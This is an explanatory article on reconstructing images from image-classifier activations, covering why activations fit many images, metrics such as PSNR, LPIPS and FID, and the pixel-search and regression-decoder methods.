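# Turning neural network activations back into images with generative models, and what it costs in compute

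## Why activations do not determine the image

A vision network computes new numbers from a picture's pixels, layer after layer, until it reaches an answer such as "toucan". The numbers a layer outputs for a given picture are that layer's activations. Inversion starts from the activations and produces an image that has them, or nearly has them. A model trained to do this is called an inverter. Algorithms for inverting small neural networks date from the 1980s. Around 2015 researchers began to invert large image classifiers, hoping to see what their layers hold, and today they use the kind of generative model that also makes pictures from text. A layer's activations usually fit a great many images, which is a difficulty for every inversion method.

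### One image through a classifier

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced several networks, including the widely used classifier ResNet50. ResNet50 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and scores it against the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the image in steps of two pixels, and each filter produces one number at each stop. The result is a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 values at each. A grid of activations like this is called a feature map. Later layers filter the map repeatedly and halve its height and width at four points, while the number of values per position grows.

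| Stage of ResNet50 | Size | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| First block | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Second block | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Third block | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Last block | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Pooled activations | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Logits | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A value in an early feature map depends on a small patch of the image, while a value in a late one depends on most of it. In AlexNet, an older classifier that appears in much of the early work on inversion, the patch is 11 pixels wide for the first layer and 195 for the last feature map, out of an image 227 pixels wide (Mahendran and Vedaldi, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*). A late map still has a spatial layout. For example, the top left cell of ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid corresponds roughly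 to the top left of the image.

After its last block, ResNet50 averages each of its 2,048 channels over the 49 positions. This pooling leaves one number per channel and no spatial layout. A final layer turns the pooled activations into 1,000 logits (raw class scores), and the softmax function converts these into probabilities.

The counts in the table are a poor measure of how much information about the image survives. The first layer outputs five times as many numbers as the image contains, but the network sets every negative value to zero and soon afterwards keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Neither step can be exactly reversed. The last block outputs two thirds as many numbers as the image contains, but they describe the image much less precisely than two thirds of its pixels would.

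Average pooling discards spatial arrangement, since shuffling the 49 positions of the last feature map leaves the averages unchanged. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, measured how this affects reconstruction. They trained one inverter on ResNet50's full 7 by 7 by 2,048 map and another of the same design on the pooled activations, then fed the resulting images back into ResNet50. The network's top prediction for the original photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction in 87% of cases with the full map, but only 47% with pooled activations. The pooled reconstructions often showed the right kind of object, such as a space shuttle or a traffic light, in the wrong arrangement.

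### Many images, one set of activations

An invariance of a layer is a property of the image that can change without changing the layer's activations. Classifiers need invariances. For example, a network that has to label an image "flamingo" wherever the bird is in the frame benefits from producing similar late activations for every position.

Mahendran and Vedaldi showed this with a search over pixels. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until its activations were close to those of a chosen photograph, then repeated the search from other random starts. From AlexNet's 1,000 logits, they obtained five clearly different images that all produced nearly the same logits. When they matched activations from the deepest layers for a photograph of a flamingo, the resulting images contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in various places and sizes. When they relaxed the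 requirement that the image be smooth, the activations still matched very well, but the images hardly resembled photographs. The set of matching images therefore includes other plausible photographs and a lot of structured noise.

Shu (2026) points out in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that matching the activations only defines a class of equivalent inputs. The search's starting point, smoothness rule and path together determine which member of that class it returns, so "the image that belongs to these activations" has no clear meaning. Shu instead traces the activations back through the computation that produced them, but this requires the original image and so can't help someone who has only the activations.

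A natural way to describe the possible images is a probability distribution, p(image | activations). An ordinary network always gives the same activations for the same image, so images with different activations get probability zero. The rest share the probability in proportion to how common they are among the pictures being considered, usually natural photographs. Images that look like structured noise get almost none, because people don't photograph such things. The distribution therefore depends on both the network, which determines the candidates, and the photographs, which determine how probable each candidate is.

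How widely the distribution spreads is a measure of what the layer discarded. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, put this in terms of information theory. Write H(x) for the entropy of the images, that is, the uncertainty about the image before one knows anything, and H(x | h) for the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations h. The information kept by the layer is then

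I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x | h).

Nobody can compute H(x | h) exactly, but an inverter that assigns an explicit probability to every image can provide an upper bound. The bound is the average negative log probability that the inverter assigns to held-out images, given their activations. A better inverter gives a tighter bound. On small classifiers with two convolutional layers, Nash and colleagues found that the information generally fell from layer to layer, as expected. By far the largest drop came between the first and second layers, although the images drawn from their inverters began to differ most visibly at later layers. They suggest that human intuition about visual information may be poorly calibrated. A layer can apparently lose a lot of fine detail without a visible change in the images.

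### The red and green ball

Suppose a layer's activations do not depend on colour, and the photograph shows a ball that is red or green with equal chance. Write red as (1, 0, 0) and green as (0, 1, 0), for the amounts of red, green and blue light. An inverter receives the activations and has to name one colour (r, g, b). If training penalises it by the squared error, its expected penalty is

½[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] + ½[r² + (1 − g)² + b²].

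The average penalty is smallest at r = 0.5, g = 0.5, b = 0, where it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever ball was in the picture. An inverter that always outputs red, or always outputs green, has a penalty of 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. Training therefore pushes the inverter towards (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is olive, even though neither ball is that colour.

The same holds for whole images. The single answer with the lowest expected squared error is always the mean of p(image | activations). An inverter that instead draws a random image from this distribution has exactly twice that expected error, here 1 instead of 0.5. A perfect sampler therefore scores about 3 decibels lower than a perfect averager on PSNR, the usual decibel scale for pixel accuracy.

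Edges and textures are averaged in the same way as the colour of the ball. If the activations leave the position of an edge uncertain by a few pixels, the mean contains a faint edge at each possible position, which looks like a blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of a black and white zebra pattern. In Euclidean distance, a flat gray patch is half as far from the pattern as a copy shifted by one stripe, even though a person would judge the shifted copy nearly perfect and the gray patch a failure.

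Adding colour to black and white photographs poses a similar problem, because an apple in such a photograph might be red, green or yellow. Training on squared error favours the mean of the possible colours, which tends towards gray and may not be a plausible colour itself. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) compared training objectives on one architecture by asking people to tell the coloured picture from the real one. Perfect colours would fool people in 50% of trials. The version trained on squared error fooled them in 21%. A version that predicted a probability for each of 313 colours reached 25%, and 32% when training also gave rare colours more weight. Predicting a distribution brought a modest gain, and the weighting added at least as much.

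*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement for inversion itself. Its inverter moves from a rough guess to a finished image, and the user chooses how many times to run the network. In theory, a single step gives the mean and many small steps give a sample. The paper inverts activations of ConvNeXt, a more recent classifier than ResNet50. Running the network once gave a PSNR of 21.87 decibels, and running it twenty times gave 20.78, so the samples were less accurate pixel by pixel. But the samples had a much better FID, 4.19 against 50.75 for the one-step images. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real image sets, so lower is better. The loss of about 1 decibel in PSNR is smaller than the theoretical 3, which is unsurprising because the network is imperfect and averages in the compressed code of an autoencoder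 rather than in pixels.

The mean is still useful. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) deliberately aimed for it in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. They wrote that they would ideally have p(image | activations), but judged that out of reach and trained a decoder to produce the "expected pre-image", the average of all natural images that could have given the activations. The sharp parts of such an image can be inferred with confidence, and the amount of blur shows the degree of invariance. When they inverted descriptors computed from grayscale images, the decoder usually coloured sky and grass correctly and left some areas gray where the colour was uncertain, for instance on people. However, a blur doesn't show which alternatives were averaged, so the olive ball could be the average of red and green or a true olive.

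### Models that draw samples

Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. With the activations as an extra input, they can sample images from p(image | activations) instead of producing its mean. Work on inversion repeatedly uses the model families below, often in combination.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that an autoencoder is a poor generator by itself because a randomly chosen code usually decodes to something meaningless. The variational autoencoder gives the codes a probabilistic structure so that random ones are usable.

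In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images harder to distinguish from real ones. A GAN makes an image in a single pass, but its training can oscillate, or its images can cover only part of the variety in the data.

Invertible neural networks, also called normalizing flows, are chains of steps that each have an exact inverse, so the network can run from an image or code to random numbers during training and from random numbers back to an image or code afterwards. They also give the exact probability of each output, which GANs and variational autoencoders do not, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025).

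Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until an image remains. In flow matching, a closely related method, a network learns which direction to move each point so that samples from a simple distribution end up distributed like images. Both methods run their network many times to generate one image.

Nash and colleagues used a further kind, the autoregressive model, which draws pixel values one after another, each depending on those already drawn.

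An inverter can produce sharp pictures without sampling from the possible images. Nash and colleagues make this criticism of the decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained with a discriminator in 2016, which produce much crisper pictures but still only one for each set of activations. Such a decoder might make every ball red. The picture would look right, and a reader could not tell from it that the layer had lost the colour.

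### Two tasks with similar names

"GAN inversion" is a different problem from inverting activations, where the image is unknown. The survey *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the latent code from which a trained generator reproduces a given image as closely as possible. For a diffusion model, the unknown is the starting noise. People do this mostly to edit photographs, by finding the code, changing it and generating again. When inverting activations, the network under study is usually a classifier, which cannot generate images.

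Inversion can also be confused with activation maximisation, which synthesises an image that excites one neuron or one class score as strongly as possible. Activation maximisation has no target photograph, and its result shows what a unit responds to in general. Inversion starts from all the activations that one photograph produced and is used to find out what they still determine about it. The two procedures can be nearly identical. Mahendran and Vedaldi remark that their inversion search becomes activation maximisation if one replaces the distance to the target activations with the response of chosen neurons.

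### What a reader of the images looks for

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, want to turn activations back into images because they can't read the activations directly. ResNet50's last block, for example, produces 100,352 numbers for one photograph. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) gives a rule for interpreting the output of an inverter that samples. When several images are sampled from the same activations, the layer kept whatever stays constant across them and discarded whatever varies. With the ball, every sample would show a round shape, but the colour would vary between red and green. The rule assumes that the inverter covers the whole distribution of images that fit the activations.

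Nash and colleagues examined samples in this way for small photographs of objects and animals. Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original. Samples from the second layer kept the objects' position, style and colour, but the fine details changed. Samples from the first fully connected layer, which mixes all positions, differed much more but kept the colour and general structure of the object.

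It was surprising that colour survives through so many layers, and this means that the ball is an idealisation. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this in 2015 with a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. Their decoder recovered the right colour each time from AlexNet's logits alone. When they set the five largest logits to zero, the reconstruction barely worsened, so most of what the logits retained about the image was in the small scores of classes that the network had rated very unlikely.

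## How to judge a reconstructed image

Comparing two inverters over thousands of photographs requires numerical measures. Researchers usually measure how close the reconstruction is to the original photograph, how well it reproduces the activations that the inverter received, and how much it looks like a real image. A good score on one measure doesn't imply a good score on the others. For example, an unrelated photograph looks real but doesn't match the original, and the structured noise that Mahendran and Vedaldi found has the right activations but doesn't resemble a photograph.

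### Is it close to the original?

PSNR, short for peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures closeness pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between original and reconstruction, averaged over all pixels and colour channels. Then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE).

At 20 decibels, the MSE is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. At 40 decibels, the root-mean-square error is 0.01. Doubling the MSE lowers the score by about 3 decibels. Calculated from the average MSE, the score is 7.8 decibels for the olive ball and 4.8 for a random choice between red and green.

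PSNR is the easiest score to reproduce because it needs no trained network. But an inverter can score higher by blurring details that the activations leave uncertain.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the two images through the activations of a fixed network, such as AlexNet. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it as

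LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − ŷₗ)‖².

The vectors yₗ and ŷₗ are the channel values of the original and the reconstruction at one position of layer l, each scaled to length 1. The weights wₗ multiply each channel separately. The inner sum runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions of the layer, and the outer sum runs over the layers.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements. People saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Across six test sets, people were 73.9% consistent with each other, where guessing would give 50%. Plain pixel distance agreed with them 63.2% of the time. Distance between AlexNet activations agreed 68.9% of the time even before any weights were fitted, which closes about half the gap between pixel distance and human consistency. LPIPS is therefore a better stand-in for human judgement than PSNR, but not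 a very good one. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that the meaning of the picture would not affect the judgements, so LPIPS is probably a weak test of whether a whole object has been reconstructed correctly.

Training an inverter on a perceptual loss, which is the same kind of distance as LPIPS, directly lowers its LPIPS and can make it look better than it is. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report a case where people clearly preferred one decoder, but the other, which had been trained with a perceptual loss, scored slightly better on LPIPS. The advantage isn't decisive, since the inverter of Perera and colleagues used no perceptual loss and still beat a competitor that did.

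### Does it reproduce the activations?

To find out, one runs the network under study on the reconstruction and compares the result, a′, with the activations a that the inverter received. A common feature distance is the cosine distance,

1 − (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖).

The cosine distance between the original activations a and the reconstructed image's activations a′ is 0 when a′ is a positive multiple of a. If every activation in a′ is twice as large as it should be, the distance is therefore still 0, although the larger activations could make a classifier much more confident. The relative distance ‖a − a′‖ / ‖a‖ detects this error.

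Feature distances are not comparable between networks. Perera and colleagues' method had a cosine distance of 0.052 on the image classifier ConvNeXt and 0.591 on Swin, another classifier, yet the Swin reconstructions had slightly better LPIPS scores. A useful baseline for each network is the distance between unrelated photographs at the same layer.

Blurring improves PSNR but not feature distance. All images in p(image | activations) share the same activations, but their average generally has different ones. When Perera and colleagues ran their inverter for one step, which gives roughly the mean, the feature distance on ConvNeXt was 0.105, twice that of the twenty-step samples. The way to game feature distance is to optimise it directly, either by searching over pixels without keeping the image natural or by using the distance as a training loss.

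Prediction agreement, a coarser check, is the share of reconstructions that the classifier gives the same top class as the original photograph. Neukirch and colleagues use a looser version in their comparison of full and pooled feature maps, counting a match if the original's top class is among the reconstruction's top five. Both versions use the network's prediction for the original rather than the true label, because a faithful reconstruction should reproduce the network's mistakes too. An inverter could score close to 100% by returning one stock photograph per class, so agreement is weak evidence about anything except the class.

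Using a second network that wasn't used in training makes the check harder to game, because noise tuned to one network is less likely to work on another. Perera and colleagues use CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and compare how it classifies the reconstruction and the original.

### Does it look like a real image?

The most direct method is to ask people. In a two-alternative forced choice test, a person sees two pictures and has to pick one. Researchers can measure realism by showing a photograph and a reconstruction and asking which is real. With a perfect inverter, people would be right 50% of the time. Researchers can also measure closeness to the original by showing it alongside two reconstructions and asking which is closer.

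Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give a formula for an ideal observer who sees one image and has to decide whether it is real:

probability of success = ½ + ½ d_TV.

The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a real image falls in the set and the probability that a reconstructed one does. The observer can always tell olive balls from real ones, so d_TV is 1. If an inverter makes every ball red, d_TV is ½ and the observer is right 75% of the time, even though each red ball looks just like a real one.

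Forced choice tests are usually small. Four people judging 64 pairs each, as in the study by Teterwak and colleagues, give 256 votes and a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a split of 53 to 47 percent could easily be chance. The judges can also choose whether to attend to colour, shape or sharpness. An experimenter can bias the result by choosing the images, so the selection should be random. Zhang and colleagues included pairs with an obvious answer to catch people who weren't paying attention.

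FID, the Fréchet inception distance, replaces people with statistics. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, turns each image into 2,048 pooled activations. For a set of real images (r) and a set of generated ones (g), one computes the mean μ of these activations and their covariance Σ, which records how much each value varies and which values vary together. Then

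FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ Σ_g)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. This is the distance between the two sets if both have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With only one number per image, it reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

In the ball example, if the one number is the amount of red light, the real balls have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An inverter that makes every ball olive has the right mean but no variety, so it scores 0.25. One that makes every ball red scores 0.5, with 0.25 from the missing variety and 0.25 from the wrong mean. An inverter that paints every red ball green and every green ball red gets a perfect score of 0, because the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

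FID doesn't measure whether a reconstruction matches its own original. Shuffling the reconstructions among the originals doesn't change the score, and an inverter that returned unrelated photographs would score very well. Measures that rate each image alone, such as MUSIQ, a network trained to rate picture quality, don't check for a match either. In Perera and colleagues' comparison, the inverter with the highest MUSIQ score had roughly twice the LPIPS distance of their own inverter.

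### Why accuracy and realism conflict

The mean of p(image | activations) has the best possible PSNR and looks blurred. One might hope that a better measure of closeness would remove the conflict, but Blau and Michaeli proved that this doesn't work in general. They call the average difference between reconstruction X̂ and original X the distortion, for any measure of difference Δ. Perceptual quality is the distance d between the distribution of reconstructions and the distribution of natural images. The best perceptual quality available at a distortion of at most D is

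P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

P(D) never rises as D grows, because every inverter that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, because switching at random between two inverters gives a point on or below the line between them. The curve is therefore steepest at the accurate end, where a small gain in accuracy sacrifices the most realism.

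The curve slopes because the most accurate inverter generally produces the wrong distribution of images. Averaging, which causes blur, is only one reason for this. Blau and Michaeli removed noise from pictures drawn from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images. An algorithm that always returns the most probable picture never blurs, but it returned more blanks as the noise increased, because the same blank image appears 5,400 times in the set while any particular digit image is rare.

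Under squared error, perfect realism never requires losing more than 3 decibels of PSNR, which is the amount a perfect sampler loses. So if a sharp inverter scores much more than 3 decibels below a good averaging one on the same activations, it is probably failing to use information that they contain. In Perera and colleagues' comparison, for example, the retrained version of FeatInv was 6.7 decibels below the best PSNR on ConvNeXt.

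Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs, using six measures of distortion. No algorithm had both the lowest distortion and the best realism on any of the six. They recommend always reporting one measure of distortion and one of realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension that adds a third quantity, the number of bits available about the image. In inversion, the layer determines how much information is available, so comparing scores across layers reveals more about the layers than about the inverters.

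Feature distance largely avoids this conflict because it measures error against the activations rather than the original image. A perfect sampler, which draws from p(image | activations), has both zero feature distance and perfect realism. Conversely, if every reconstruction has the right activations and the reconstructions as a whole follow the distribution of natural photographs, the sampler must be drawing from p(image | activations). This follows because each photograph has only one set of activations, so no image can be a correct reconstruction for two different sets. No finite test can confirm either condition exactly, but this is a strong reason to read feature distance and realism together.

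### What is wrong with FID, and the alternatives

FID depends on details unrelated to the inverter, such as sample size. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, computed it for real ImageNet photographs against the full training set. A sample of 10,000 scored 4.13, while a sample of 50,000 scored 0.85. Inversion studies often use fewer than 10,000 images (Perera and colleagues had 4,474), so their FIDs can't be compared with published scores based on 50,000. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) adds that different ways of resizing identical images shift FID by several points, and that Inception's activations fail tests for a Gaussian distribution. Two very different sets of images can have an FID of 0 if their activations have the same mean and covariance.

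Very low FID scores no longer separate good images from bad ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training set, and that several generators score lower. Yet in a test with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people preferred the real photographs to the best generator's images. The paper also shows that a model can be trained on FID directly. A deliberately overtrained model reached 2.09 despite obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. *AdvFD* (2026) also trains on a Fréchet distance, and the score is no longer an independent test for models trained this way.

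Some alternatives keep the formula but take activations from a newer network, often DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Yang and colleagues average over six networks, after dividing each distance by the one for real validation photographs, so real photographs score 1.00. Their best model at the usual resolution of 256 by 256 pixels scored 1.89. They don't regard this measure as a replacement for human judges. Other alternatives change how the two sets are compared. *APEX* (2026) describes kernel distances, which compare sets of activations from Inception or CLIP without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

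Other measures separate realism from variety. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within a certain radius of some real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall within a certain radius of some generated one. The radius can be far too large to detect obvious flaws. When Vashist and colleagues added visible distortions to 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00. They propose measuring realism by the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and variety by the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. In the same experiment, the realism distance rose steadily with the distortion. It also separated two generators with nearly equal FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, at 76.17 for a GAN and 58.00 for a diffusion model (lower is better).

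Changing the network is worth the small effort when judging an inverter, and the nearest-image distances help to locate failures. But all of these measures compare whole sets, so shuffling the reconstructions would not change the scores.

### A minimum set of measures

All of the tests below run on a single GPU, except the forced choice test. Scores are comparable only when the layer, test images and resolution are the same.

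| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| PSNR | It is easy to reproduce, and a high value beside a poor FID reveals averaging. |
| LPIPS, with a note of any perceptual loss in training | It follows human judgements of similarity better than PSNR does. |
| Feature distance, beside its value for unrelated photographs | It tests directly whether the image has the given activations. |
| Prediction agreement, for the inverted classifier and for an unrelated network | The first shows whether the class survived, and the second helps to expose noise tuned to one network. |
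| FID and the same distance with DINOv2, with the number of images and the resizing method | They detect blur, artifacts and missing variety, and a second network makes gaming harder. |
| A forced choice test on randomly selected images, with the number of votes | It can reveal faults that the automatic measures miss, including those that training has optimised. |

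## Two simple methods to try first: searching over pixels and regression

The first method searches over pixels for an image whose activations match those of the original photograph. It requires a copy of the network but no training. The second, regression, trains a decoder to predict the image from the activations under squared error. Both methods are about a decade old and need only one GPU. On AlexNet's deepest layers, the decoder recovers colours that the search loses, so the two methods give contradictory impressions of how much colour information those layers keep.

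### Following the gradient to the pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi leave the network's weights fixed and treat the pixels as the unknowns. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fill an image with random noise, so that the activations are the only information about the photograph.
2. Run the network on this image and compare its activations at the chosen layer with the target activations.
3. Use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, to compute how a small change in each pixel would change the mismatch.
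4. Move all pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, then go back to step 2.

Apart from a constant that rescales the pixels, the quantity to minimise is

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − a‖² / ‖a‖² + λ₁ Σ |xᵢⱼ|⁶ + λ₂ Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²].

Φ(x) stands for the activations of the image x, and a for the target. The first term is the mismatch, which is 0 for a perfect match. The second term keeps pixel values in a normal range. Because of the sixth power, doubling a pixel's distance from the mean multiplies its penalty by 64, so the penalty is tiny for moderate values and large for extreme ones. The third term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the image smooth. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

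The smoothness term squares each difference in brightness between neighboring pixels, so it penalizes sudden jumps more than gradual changes. A rise of 10 brightness levels adds 100 to the penalty if it happens in one jump, but only 10 if it happens in ten equal steps. Without squaring, both would add 10, and the search would produce isolated bright spikes. Squaring removes the spikes but also washes out real edges.

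Each update adds the new gradient step to 0.9 times the previous update, which smooths the path, and a few hundred updates are enough. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) refine this method by scaling all the terms to be around 1 for a reasonable image, so that nearly the same settings work for every layer. They also shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each update, which generally gives crisper results, and turn the shifts off for the last 50 of 350 updates.

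Searching over pixels still requires choosing the strength of the smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried three strengths on 100 photographs and measured the remaining mismatch in AlexNet's activations as a percentage of the average distance between different photographs' activations.

| AlexNet layer | Weak penalty | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
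| Third convolutional layer | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Last feature map | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Logits | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

They chose the weak penalty for the early layers, because the activations there already determine the image almost completely and smoothing only makes the reconstruction worse. They chose the strongest penalty for the last feature map and all later layers because it made the images easier to interpret, although it gave a worse match.

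### Without the penalty, the search finds noise

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) dropped the penalties and searched only for an image to which a classifier of handwritten digits would assign chosen class probabilities. Two of their classifiers were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly pass information between them. Starting from a random image, a root-finding algorithm adjusted the pixels for up to 30 iterations. The classifiers gave the resulting images a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for any other, but the images looked like random noise. One of these classifiers correctly identified 99.8% of real digits.

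Their second method shows where the noise can come from. It works backwards through small fully connected networks, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer outputs the sum of two pixels. The pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both give 1, so the output isn't enough to recover the pixels. The input changes that leave a layer's output the same form its null space. A digit image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), so the null space of a single layer with ten outputs has at least 774 dimensions. At every layer, Pattichis and colleagues added a random vector from the null space. With one layer, the images still looked somewhat like digits, but with two or more they looked completely random.

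This is an extreme case, because ten probabilities constrain an image far less than a feature map does. It is weak evidence about the early layers of a large classifier, which Mahendran and Vedaldi found easy to invert. But when they inverted AlexNet's last layers with a weak penalty, the images also barely resembled photographs, so the problem isn't limited to digits. For deep layers, much of the result's resemblance to a picture comes from the penalty the researcher chose.

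### Robust classifiers need no penalty

For an ordinary classifier, a change too small for a person to notice can be enough to alter the answer. An adversarially robust classifier has learned to resist such changes, because its training minimises the loss on the worst one:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ].

For each photograph x with label y, an inner search looks for the change δ that most increases the loss L, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed photograph. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet50 this way, limiting the size of δ to ε = 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size would move each colour value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

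They then inverted the pooled activations with a pixel search of 10,000 steps and no penalty, often starting from an unrelated photograph. With a standard ResNet50, the result tended to look like the starting photograph, even though its activations nearly matched those of the target image. With the robust network, the result resembled the target image in its main features. This also worked from random noise, and for objects from classes that were not in the network's training data.

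The difference comes from how much the search has to change the starting image. Engstrom and colleagues limited the total change and recorded how close the activations could get to the target. A small change was enough in the standard network, but in the robust network the search couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. Faint structured noise is therefore no longer enough to match the target, and the search has to build visible features of it.

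The robust ResNet50 was less accurate than a standard one, classifying 57.90% of ImageNet test images correctly compared with 76.13%. Training it is also slower, with roughly eight times as much computation, because each batch needs seven steps of the inner search before the weights change. Engstrom and colleagues released their trained models, so trying the search doesn't require training one.

They also argue that smoothness penalties and trained decoders make an inversion less faithful to the network, because they add information from outside it. This is fair, but robust training builds a similar assumption into the network itself by training it to ignore small changes that people ignore. Images from a robust ResNet50 show only what that network kept, and people usually want to understand a standard ResNet50.

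### Training a decoder by regression

Dosovitskiy and Brox took the other route. They ran AlexNet on the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs and trained a decoder f to predict each photograph x from its activations a, by minimising

Σ ‖x − f(a)‖².

AlexNet's weights stayed fixed. The decoder blurs details that the activations don't determine, because predicting the average of the possible images minimises squared error. It needs no hand-designed penalty, because it learns what photographs look like from the training set.

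The decoder for the logits starts with three fully connected layers that turn the 1,000 numbers into 4,096, which it rearranges into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 values at each position. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the height and width, ending at 128 by 128 pixels. An up-convolutional layer replaces each value with a 2 by 2 block, with the value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, then slides learned filters over the enlarged grid to fill the gaps. Going by these sizes, the decoder has about 40 million weights, over 90% of them in the fully connected layers. A feature map already has a spatial layout, so its decoder doesn't need fully connected layers. The decoder for AlexNet's last feature map uses three ordinary convolutional layers and then five up-convolutional ones, which enlarge the grid from 6 by 6 positions to 192 by 192 pixels.

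Each AlexNet layer needed its own decoder, trained on the photographs in batches of 64. Training took from 15 passes through the photographs for the shallower decoders to 60 for the deeper ones.

The reconstructions from the five convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, with fewer fine details at each layer. Quality dropped most clearly at the first fully connected layer, where the error was roughly double that of the last convolutional layer. Images reconstructed from the second fully connected layer and the logits were blurry but still had the right colours and the rough position of large objects. AlexNet's class probabilities contain the same information as the logits, apart from one constant added to every score, so they also preserve colour and rough position.

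The recoloured apple makes this result convincing. A decoder could make grass green just because grass is usually green, but apples aren't usually blue, so the blue must have come from the activations. It also makes sense that the activations kept the colour, because AlexNet's label depended on it. AlexNet labelled the red apple a pomegranate, the green one a Granny Smith and the blue one a croquet ball, each with a probability of at least 0.93.

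Dosovitskiy and Brox also set all the non-zero activations of the first fully connected layer to the same value, and the reconstruction hardly changed. Setting a random half of them to zero did much more damage. Nearly all of this layer's information about the image is therefore in which units are active, rather than how active they are. They also trained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, as an autoencoder, and could then recover the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. This layer is therefore large enough to hold the picture, and the details that the ordinary decoder misses were lost because AlexNet was trained to classify.

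### Why the two methods disagree about colour

Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their reconstructions with those of the pixel search. The search gave sharper images, but from the higher layers it completely lost the colour and position of objects. The apple experiment shows that these layers are not invariant to colour, although one would conclude from the search images alone that they are invariant to both colour and position.

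A likely explanation is that the search sums its mismatch over all activations, so the large ones dominate. In the logits, most of the information about the image is in the small scores, so an image can have the wrong colours and still have a low mismatch. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in many of their results and argued that the network causes them, since the penalty treats all colours equally and the green also appeared for ten photographs that contained no green. They may be right, but the green areas don't show that the layer has lost the original colour.

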